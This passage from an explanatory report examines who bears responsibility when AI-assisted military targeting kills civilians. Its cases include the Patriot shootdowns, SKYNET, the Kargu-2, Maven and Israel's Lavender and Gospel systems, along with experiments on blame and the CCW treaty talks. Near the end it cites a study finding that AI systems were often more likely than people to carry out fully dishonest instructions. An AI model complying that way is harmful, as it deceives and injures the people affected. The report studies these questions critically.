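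In the second version, the software recommends the clinic because of a database entry that an analyst had reported as out of date. But a manager decided not to pay for a review, and the commander approved the list without the final check. A spokesperson says that the AI made a mistake. That may be true of the software's last step, but there is no responsibility gap, because at least the manager and the commander could have acted differently and had reason to.

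It may still be impossible to convict the manager or the commander. The manager may never have thought about this particular clinic, and the commander may have honestly believed that the target was military. A civil court may also have no power to hear the case. This gap in the law or its enforcement doesn't show that the machine was responsible or that nobody was, and legislators could narrow it by creating new forms of liability.

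Woodcock and Dorsey expect the two versions to become harder to tell apart, because the more information passes through these systems, the harder it is to establish what people knew and what they ignored. If the analyst's report about the clinic had been lost, for instance, outsiders could mistake the second version for an unforeseeable software error. They think this difficulty complicates the attribution of legal responsibility but does not remove that responsibility.

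## Which earlier strikes were attributed to machines, and what had the machines done?

A spokesperson who says that the AI made a mistake may be describing a real software fault and still be misleading people about the strike. Misattribution means giving a machine, or a person, a larger part in causing a strike than the evidence supports. It can happen in three ways:

- The machine did not cause the strike. People may assume that it did because they know the armed force has such a system.
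- The machine contributed, but naming it hides choices that people made, such as how long reviewers had to check each target.
- People blame an operator for something the system did and the operator could hardly have prevented.

To tell these apart, an outsider needs to know what the system did at each step and who chose its settings. Armed forces seldom publish either, so some well-known cases remain unresolved.

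### Taking the blame and avoiding it

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest the controls of an automated system can absorb blame, which protects the system at that person's expense. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where it began and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

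People in charge can also shift blame away from themselves. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes a hypothetical university department head who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do so but doesn't want to anger the colleagues who teach it. She gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote against the subject, and when her colleagues complain, she tells them the committee decided.

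Rubel and his co-authors call this agency laundering, by comparison with mixing illegal cash into a legitimate business. Someone launders their agency if five things are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They give a process, a person or an organisation some causal part in it.
3. They suggest that this process or person has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
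4. In this way they obscure how much they caused themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for events for which they are responsible.

A commander who uses software to rank targets meets the first two conditions and hasn't yet done anything wrong. The commander would meet the other three by also ordering staff to accept the ranking unchecked and, after a bad strike, saying only that a highly accurate system had selected the target. If the commander admitted giving the order, there would be no laundering, although the order might still be unlawful.

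### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The two Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq are among the clearest cases of machine error killing people. On 23 March 2003, a US battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers at the console believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

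A British board of inquiry identified several causes. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for Iraq because they covered types from all over the world. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of what else was in the air. Their training had focused on recognising threats and had done little to help them spot false alarms.

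On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Patriot did misidentify both aircraft, but blaming only the software would leave out the people who wrote broad criteria, deployed a battery without its communications equipment, or left it in automatic mode. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had a minute to reject the classification and little independent information to check it against, so blaming only them would make them a moral crumple zone.

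### Was SKYNET killing thousands of people?

In February 2016 the technology website Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), might be killing thousands of innocent people in Pakistan. The evidence came from NSA slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. They describe machine-learning software that searched the phone records of about 55 million people for anyone who travelled and communicated like an al-Qaeda courier. The software gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who met militants as part of his job.

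The article's criticism of the method was reasonable. The NSA had only a handful of known couriers to train and test the software on. At one setting in the slides, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of people, which would be 99,000 out of 55 million.

That number is also evidence against the headline. Most estimates put the total killed by US drones in Pakistan, including militants, in the low thousands, and the strikes peaked in 2010, about two years before the slides. The United States cannot have been killing everyone SKYNET flagged. It might have used the scores alongside other intelligence, since Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that the country killed people based on metadata. But no published evidence connects a particular strike to SKYNET.

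Nothing on the public record, then, shows that the machine caused the strikes it was blamed for. Blaming it also drew attention away from a policy that people had certainly adopted. In what officials called signature strikes, the CIA attacked men because they behaved like militants, without knowing their names.

### Did a drone hunt soldiers by itself in Libya?

In spring 2021 several news outlets reported that an autonomous drone might have attacked people for the first time. Live Science ran the headline *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya with no human input*. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* said it was unclear whether the attack had killed any soldiers.

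Both articles relied on the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The panel's 548-page report discusses the drone in parts of two paragraphs. They describe the retreat of forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar after the rival Government of National Accord began an offensive on 27 March 2020. According to the panel, unmanned combat aircraft, "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and other loitering munitions hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

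This passage supports much less than the headlines claimed. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 carried out any particular attack. The passage describes weapons programmed to attack without a data link, but such weapons may also be able to attack under an operator's control. It attributes no death to the Kargu-2, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted within months that the report did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The panel listed the drone among weapons that Turkey had supplied in breach of the embargo, but the annex on it is an infographic that describes no attack.

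STM has denied that the Kargu-2 can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had an obvious interest in denying this, and its denial doesn't establish what happened.

No autonomous attack took place if operators guided every Kargu-2 to its target. If somebody launched one in an autonomous mode, the machine selected the individual target, but a person had still chosen to release it over a retreating army. Such an attack might not have been the first by an autonomous weapon, since the same list of embargo breaches includes a Harpy, which finds radars by itself. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher, told Live Science that the potentially new element was an autonomous weapon that incorporated AI.

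### A death in Iraq that may have involved Maven

On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US soldiers in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". She said machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped find the targets.

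One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later admitted to one civilian casualty from that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation with The Independent, put these facts together and suggested that this was the first time the United States had admitted killing a civilian in a strike that used AI.

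Central Command gave contradictory answers. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The first statement may mean only that the investigators found no mention of AI in the file. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, reports that they have not so far covered the technology used to choose the target.

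Even a log showing that Maven had found the car would not establish that Maven caused al-Rawi's death. The car may have been the intended target, in which case the important failure could have come later, if nobody noticed a person standing next to it or if someone noticed and accepted the risk. Moore's remarks make it plausible that software was involved, but they concern all of that night's targets. The record does not establish whether AI played a part in al-Rawi's death.

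### What officers said about the Gospel and Lavender

The war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 has produced much more detailed allegations about two decision-support systems, the Gospel, which marks buildings, and Lavender, which marks people.

The Israeli military itself publicised the Gospel. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that the military said the system helped it select many of its targets in real time, in a campaign that had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. In November, the Israeli publication +972 Magazine had reported that the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically. One of the magazine's sources, quoted by Common Dreams, said that staff had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and could now produce 100 in a day, with no time to study each one in depth.

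+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) followed in April. It relies on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Fortune (2024) could not verify those accounts.

By these accounts, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for similar people among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit describes a system of this kind and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people.

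At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was male. An officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from serving as a stamp of approval.

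This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man. B. said that most of the errors occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The officers were following a procedure that did not require them to look at the evidence, so automation bias doesn't explain why such errors got through.

Other programs then watched for the marked men to come home. One, which the army called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a man entered his family's house. The officers said the army usually bombed junior targets there with unguided bombs, to save the more expensive guided ones. Two said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For senior commanders it sometimes accepted more than 100, and one officer said it accepted about 300 for the strike on a brigade commander, Ayman Nofal. By comparison,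 a US general who had helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

### How far the 10% error rate can be trusted

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people with no link to Hamas. That estimate could easily be too low. A sample of a few hundred names is enough to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points, but the result applies only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, and that under broader definitions the machine began to list police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold normally brings in more mistakes, and none of the officers mentioned a second sample.

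The check also measured links to Hamas, which was a governing party as well as an armed group. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

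The officers' accounts are also hard to fit into one timeline. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save bombs. Yet the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, and another source said everyone on the list went into the tracking programs some weeks after the war began. The officers may have served in different units or remembered the dates differently, so nobody can tell from these interviews how many of the roughly 15,000 Palestinians killed in the first six weeks, by the Gaza health ministry's count, died because of Lavender.

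### What the Israeli military replied

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. They described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of people whom the army could attack. Under their directives, analysts must verify each target independently, and commanders must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The IDF said that most of the munitions they used were precision-guided and that trained pilots could drop the others accurately. They also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

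Much of this reply is about what the army's rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored those rules, or if commanders treated a brief look at a name as an independent examination.

The army's denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In 2023 the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence gave a lecture about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained a recording and the slides, he said the army had used it in Gaza in May 2021. He also said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture came before the war, so it can't confirm the 20-second checks or the limits on civilian deaths. But it is good evidence that the army had the kind of tool it later said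 it did not use.

### Which settings people chose

The table sets out the stages of an attack on a suspected junior militant, assuming that the officers' accounts are true.

| Stage | Officers' account | Who or what decided | Military's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be attacked | Every member of the armed wings, whatever their rank | The army, after 7 October | Members of an armed group are lawful targets, and the legal policy did not change |
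| Rating each person | 1 to 100, by similarity to known militants | Software, using training data that people selected | No AI system makes such predictions |
| Threshold | Lower on days with few targets | Officers, under pressure for more targets | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives |
| Checking the name | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | The army, after its sample check | Analysts must examine each target independently |
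| Place of attack | The family home, usually at night | The army chose homes, and software reported when the man arrived | There was no policy to kill tens of thousands of people at home |
| Weapon | Unguided bombs | The army, to save guided ones | Staff choose a suitable munition for each target |
| Permitted civilian deaths | 15 or 20, and for a time 5 | The army | Commanders assess each strike individually |

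Software produced the rating and the alert, but people chose nearly everything else and could change those choices quickly. B. said that the limit on civilian deaths fell from 15 to 5 after the first week, which made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and that the army then raised it again.

The 20-second check was also a human choice. Checking 37,000 names at that speed takes about 206 hours of staff time. If 20 officers had worked 12-hour shifts, they could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in about 26 days. One officer defended the faster method by saying that junior militants weren't worth the staff time.

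A hypothetical example illustrates how much these choices mattered. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 homes to kill one marked man in each, 10% of the men are wrongly marked, and each strike also kills ten other people, all civilians. One officer used the figure of ten to illustrate a typical house. The strikes would kill 900 militants and 10,100 civilians, including the 100 wrongly marked men.

With perfect software, the army would have skipped the 100 wrong homes and killed 9,000 civilians, about 11% fewer. If it had kept the imperfect software but attacked the same 1,000 men away from home, killing one bystander each time, 1,100 civilians would have died. In this example, the decision to attack families at home causes many more civilian deaths than the software's errors do. However, the army might have found far fewer of the men away from home, since the officers said that it bombed homes partly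 because people were easier to locate there.

Lavender was still important. The army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and its older procedure, in which staff gathered evidence on each person separately, could handle only a few dozen senior ones. Without software, the army could still have decided to bomb junior militants at home, but it could not have found tens of thousands of candidates in a few weeks. Lavender also probably added several thousand innocent men to the list.

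If the officers' accounts are accurate, the machine therefore contributed to the strikes in Gaza, but naming it as the cause hides human choices. The Lavender report sometimes hides them itself. Its headline describes an AI machine "directing" the bombing, and it attributes thousands of deaths to the program's decisions, although officers it interviewed described commanders loosening one limit after another. By contrast, a source in the magazine's earlier report on the Gospel said of deaths in family homes that "everything is intentional" and that the army knew how many civilians to expect in each house.

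The official statements played down the machine and insisted that people were in charge. Because the military did not say that a machine had made the decisions, the statements are not agency laundering as Rubel and his co-authors define it. Something closer to laundering may have happened inside the army, where officers considered the list reliable because of the 90% figure and could act as if the decision had already been made. "The machine did it coldly," B. said. "And that made it easier." He trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

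Officers like B. could also become moral crumple zones. Their names would be on the approvals, so an investigator could find them more easily than the people who had decided that checking a target's sex was enough. But the officers did have some power. One added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision, and that such decisions were not made at high levels.

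## Do people blame the machine when civilians are killed?

An official who says "the AI did it" wants listeners to blame the software instead of the people who used it. This works only if listeners are willing to blame a machine and then blame the people less. Psychologists have tested both conditions by describing the same attack to different groups and changing only whether a human or a machine carried it out. Others have studied whether operators feel less responsible when a machine helps them decide.

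### Are people willing to blame a machine at all?

Sparrow thought people would not blame the machine. He wrote that we "typically baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. This prediction about ordinary people is separate from his philosophical argument that machines can't deserve blame.

In three surveys published as *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle and colleagues had participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI deciding whether to carry out or cancel a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Both options were risky, and the strike might kill a child. Malle and Scheutz summarise research of this kind in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021). They report that many people judge machines' life-and-death decisions in moral terms and think machines and humans should decide by the same norms.

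Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame a machine less than a human for breaking the same norm. Shank and DeSanti used real cases in which an AI had broken a moral norm, and their participants judged it less harshly than they judged humans. In several other experiments, mostly outside the military, people blamed machines as much as humans or more.

### The general and the robot pilot

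Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's example into an experiment in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to bomb an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Half the participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

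The researchers recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after removing those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. Participants rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7. They rated each one's causal responsibility first, to make them less likely to confuse causing the deaths with being at fault for them.

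Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and near the middle in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI.

The table shows these differences in standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The last row comes from a 2023 draft by Kneer and Christen, which included figures for the pilot and general together.

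| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| How much more responsible the human pilot was than the AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more responsible the general was if he sent the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Difference in the average rating of pilot and general together | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

None of the differences in the last row was statistically significant. Kneer and Christen conclude that people's desire to hold someone responsible is about the same whether or not a machine was involved. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest change. Across all three countries the difference was 0.16, and a rough calculation from the sample size gives a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

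The story may also have encouraged people to blame the machine. Participants read that EMEX2 could make its own decisions and were then asked how responsible it was. People might be less willing to blame a program that ranks buildings on a map. Kneer and Christen don't know why participants blamed the AI. They suggest that people may wrongly see such systems as malicious or reckless, or may talk as if the systems had intentions without believing it.

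### Does the machine's share reduce the commander's?

These results count against the simplest version of the worry, that blaming the AI protects the general. His rating rose in all three countries when he sent an AI instead of a human pilot. American and German participants held him responsible for what the AI did, but not clearly for what a human pilot did.

However, there was one fewer person to blame. In an invented example that fits the pattern, a human pilot gets a blame rating of 5.8 and the general gets 4.2. When an AI replaces the pilot, the machine gets 4.6 and the general gets 5.2. The total hardly changes, from 10 to 9.8, but the blame on people drops from 10 to 5.2, and no court can punish the machine for the rest. The general gets more blame than before, but is the only person the victims' relatives can accuse, and they consider the general less responsible than they would have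 considered a human pilot.

Whether the machine reduces or increases the blame people receive depends on whether we look at the general alone or at everyone involved. The general received more blame when he worked with an autonomous system than when he worked with a human pilot. Kneer and Christen write that people "partly exculpate" those higher up the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system, which is misleading as a description of the general. It fits only if we compare him with the pilot in the other version of the story, who dropped the bomb himself.

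An experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), which Kneer and Christen cite, found that superiors could escape punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. Kneer and Christen call this consistent with their own finding, but again they are comparing the general with the human pilot. If we compare generals who delegated to a machine with generals who delegated to a person, the two experiments seem to conflict, possibly because Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility and not punishment. People may think a superior is responsible and still be reluctant to punish them for something they didn't do directly.

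Philosophers would also disagree about whether the extra blame for the general was fair. If Sparrow is right that nobody can control such a weapon, participants were making the general a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for what a machine did outside their control. His critics would say the general deserved the extra blame for choosing to send a machine that might kill civilians.

The philosopher John Danaher predicted in 2016 that machines would create "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen discuss two possible effects. People might lose trust in the courts if judges keep refusing to convict anyone, or they might get used to unpunished deaths and stop demanding punishment even when a commander was at fault. Their experiment supports Danaher's assumption that people want to hold someone responsible, but an experiment in which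 people read one story once can't show how attitudes would change over years of such cases.

The experiment also differs from most real strikes involving AI. The victims were soldiers trying to surrender, not civilians, and the pilot bombed them deliberately. The experiment does not show how people would divide responsibility among a decision-support system, the officer who approved its proposal and the general. All three countries are rich democracies, and people elsewhere may judge differently.

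### How responsible operators feel

Operators may start to shift responsibility to the machine long before anyone investigates a strike. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, military ethicists are divided about AI decision support. Optimists expect that better target identification will save civilians, while pessimists fear that soldiers will show less restraint if they feel a decision isn't really theirs.

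*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators. Each round showed a grid with groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two thirds of rounds, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. In the difficult rounds, an attack could kill 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies, with a probability between 10% and 50% depending on their distance. With 20 allies nearby, for example, an attack would kill four on average at a 20% risk, fewer than holding fire would, but six at a 30% risk.

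The cadets did the task with three levels of help from a computer. At the lowest level, the computer only marked the area around the enemy. At the middle level, it also showed a scale of the risk to allies. At the highest level, it recommended whether to attack. After each set of rounds, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). Their average rating fell from 84 to 72 with the risk scale, and to 59 with the recommendation. Both were significantly lower than 84, but the difference between 72 and 59 was not significant.

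The computer's help made no significant difference to a second measure. After each decision, the cadets heard a tone and estimated how long it had come after their keypress. People usually perceive this gap as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so psychologists use it as an indirect measure of how far people feel they caused the result. In an earlier flight simulation by Berberian and colleagues, however, this measure also declined as automation increased. Perhaps the cadets felt just as strongly that they had acted, but thought it reasonable to claim less responsibility when a computer had helped.

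Their decisions also changed very little. They did not attack significantly more often when they had more help. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94% of rounds with the least help, 93% with the risk scale and 96% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the last two figures was statistically significant. The pessimists' argument depends on people taking less care when they feel less responsible, and this experiment doesn't show that they do.

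The study couldn't test that link very well, though. The recommendation always favoured the option with lower expected losses (or one of two equal options), so a cadet who followed it without thinking would still have chosen well. The lives at risk were those of allied soldiers, whom cadets may care about more than foreign civilians. Salatino and colleagues also designed the study as a pilot to develop the method, and 31 cadets are too few to detect small effects. Even with the recommendation, the cadets still felt largely responsible, averaging 59 on a scale that goes down to −100.

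*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a similar task, tested what happens when the machine is wrong. Military cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, with or without an AI adviser that sometimes gave obviously bad advice, and with more or less time. The AI made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, although time pressure did not increase this effect. They also felt less responsible with the AI, especially under time pressure, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong.

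This is reassuring only about errors that people notice. An officer who approves a strike on a school that the software has labelled a barracks doesn't know there is anything to correct. The officer may feel fully responsible on learning what the building was, but by then it is too late to check it more carefully.

Experiments about money provide stronger evidence that people behave worse when they can act through a machine. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. The more generous participants were more likely to involve the AI, so selfish people choosing it more often can't easily explain the difference. The generous participants apparently felt worse about keeping the money, so they had more to gain from sharing the decision.

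The machine's compliance may add to the problem, because a human subordinate who refuses an order gives the person in charge a reason to reconsider. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that AI systems were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

These experiments involved small sums and no enemy, and a targeting officer usually gains nothing personally by hitting the wrong building. The results are more relevant to a commander who already wants a looser standard, such as a higher limit on civilian deaths, and would find that standard easier to adopt if a system applied it.

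### Support is not blame

Much of the research on public opinion is about whether people approve of military AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses their views on six uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force.

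Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine did more by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. But people who thought AI was generally beneficial were much more likely to support its military uses. This belief predicted support better than their views on war or on machines making life-and-death decisions. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may consider military AI a strategic necessity.

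Information about errors also affects attitudes to autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that these attitudes depended considerably on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated systems. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested how people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded to information about targeting risks. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, responses were similar in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall.

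None of these results shows whom people would blame for a particular strike. Someone who supports military AI because they expect it to be accurate could be especially angry with a general whose staff used it carelessly, while an opponent of these systems could blame the politicians who bought them more than the officer who approved the target. The nine-country survey also took place before the strike on the school in Minab, so it can't show how that strike affected opinion.

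### When an official says that the AI did it

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) use "cause selection" for the problem of picking out which elements of a complex situation caused the harm. An official who blames the AI is trying to make that selection for the public.

None of the experiments described here tests whether blaming the machine works as an excuse. Kneer and Christen warn that people with dubious motives could use machines as scapegoats, but nobody in their story does so. Participants read in the story that an AI flew the aircraft and decided for itself, so they have no reason to doubt it. After a real strike, the public would hear this from a government that benefits if they believe it, and journalists or the software's manufacturer would probably dispute it.

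The existing results allow opposite predictions about whether blaming an AI would work as an excuse. It might work, because people are willing to blame machines and, in the experiment by Feier and colleagues, superiors who delegated to a machine escaped some punishment. But an official who blames an AI also admits that someone used one. Participants blamed the general more for sending a machine, so an official might do better by not mentioning the software and letting people assume that a junior officer made a mistake.

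An experiment could test this by describing the same strike to several groups and varying only the official's statement. One group would read that the AI had selected the target, another that an analyst had made a mistake, and a third that an investigation was under way. Participants would then rate how much blame and punishment the commander, the analyst, the government and the manufacturer deserved. The researchers could then reveal that an officer had approved the target without looking at a recent photograph, and ask for new ratings. If the group that heard about the AI still blamed the officer less than the others did, blaming the AI would have shielded the officer even after the facts came out.

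## What international rules have been proposed, and what has been agreed?

Governments agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines, but did not settle whether autonomous weapons need new law. Most now want a treaty. In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that works on these weapons, adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. In November the CCW's members gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

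### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

The ICRC set out the best-known proposal in May 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack human beings.

The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would largely apply the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. The ban on targeting people would go further, because the law now lets armies attack enemy fighters with any lawful weapon. The ICRC objects on ethical grounds to a machine taking a human life on the basis of sensor readings. Its practical concern is that a sensor may not be able to distinguish soldiers who are still fighting from those who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects.

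Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within four kinds of limit:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature.
- **Duration, area and scale:** small enough for a person to judge the specific attack.
- **Situation:** for example, only places without civilians.
- **Supervision:** a person must be able to intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

In law, a tank is a military objective "by nature", while a house becomes one only if troops use it and stops being one when they leave. An ICRC delegate defended this limit during the experts' final session. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, the delegate said that such targets are much less likely to be protected civilian objects by the time the weapon strikes.

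Diplomats call a proposal that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest a "two-tier" approach, but they disagree about which weapons to ban. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes a version from a group of European states. These states wanted the CCW to recognise that weapons are unlawful if they cannot comply with international law or if they operate completely outside human control. For other autonomous weapons, they proposed human control throughout the weapon's life, accountability, and measures to reduce risk. Their proposal has no separate ban on targeting people, so it might allow an autonomous gun that fires at soldiers in an empty desert, which the ICRC would forbid.

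### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty accept that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but they complain that it doesn't specify how much control people must have over them.

The experts' own debate supports this complaint. Norway's delegate argued that the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change, so a decision before launch will not always be enough. Israel's delegate said that the law does not require a human determination for each use. Suppose a munition strikes a clinic during its fifth hour of searching for targets. The commander may have broken the law on Norway's reading by sending a weapon that nobody could redirect, while careful measures before launch might have been enough on Israel's. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and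 interpretations" that could undermine the law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September.

A clearer rule could also make violations easier to prove. Investigators have difficulty establishing what a commander knew, but they could check whether an attack exceeded an agreed limit on area or time. Exceeding that limit would still not be a war crime unless states made it one. Panama's delegate argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law.

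Timing is another reason. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, a speech to diplomats, the ICRC's president said that the chance to regulate these weapons before they are widely used was "rapidly shrinking". States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them much, and states usually find it easier to give up a weapon that nobody relies on yet. For some autonomous weapons, the chance to regulate them that early may already have passed.

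A treaty would have two serious weaknesses. It would not bind states that refused to join, and those would probably include some of the main producers. It would also be hard to verify, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting. Inspectors could count missiles but could not easily establish how an army had configured them on a particular date.

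### Why the United States, Russia and Israel object

These three governments hold that existing law is sufficient, but for different reasons.

The United States objects to a single standard for very different weapons. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) illustrates this position with a system that defends against drones in a high-threat area, which may need less human input during use than a loitering munition in a city. American delegates also argue that fixed standards would handicap their forces against enemies who ignore the standards, and that commanders, operators and designers remain accountable anyway. The United States supports practical guidance and national policy, such as its own directive, instead of a treaty.

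The first argument is strong against a rule with fixed numbers, such as a maximum of two hours, but weaker against the drafts in Geneva. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or duration. They would have required armies to be able to limit both, with the limits depending on the circumstances. The real disagreement was about whether these measures should be compulsory.

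In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan's delegate later gave a good reason to resist the word "care". The word describes how a person behaves, while control also depends on what the person can do. An officer could launch a munition with great care and still be unable to limit what it did next.

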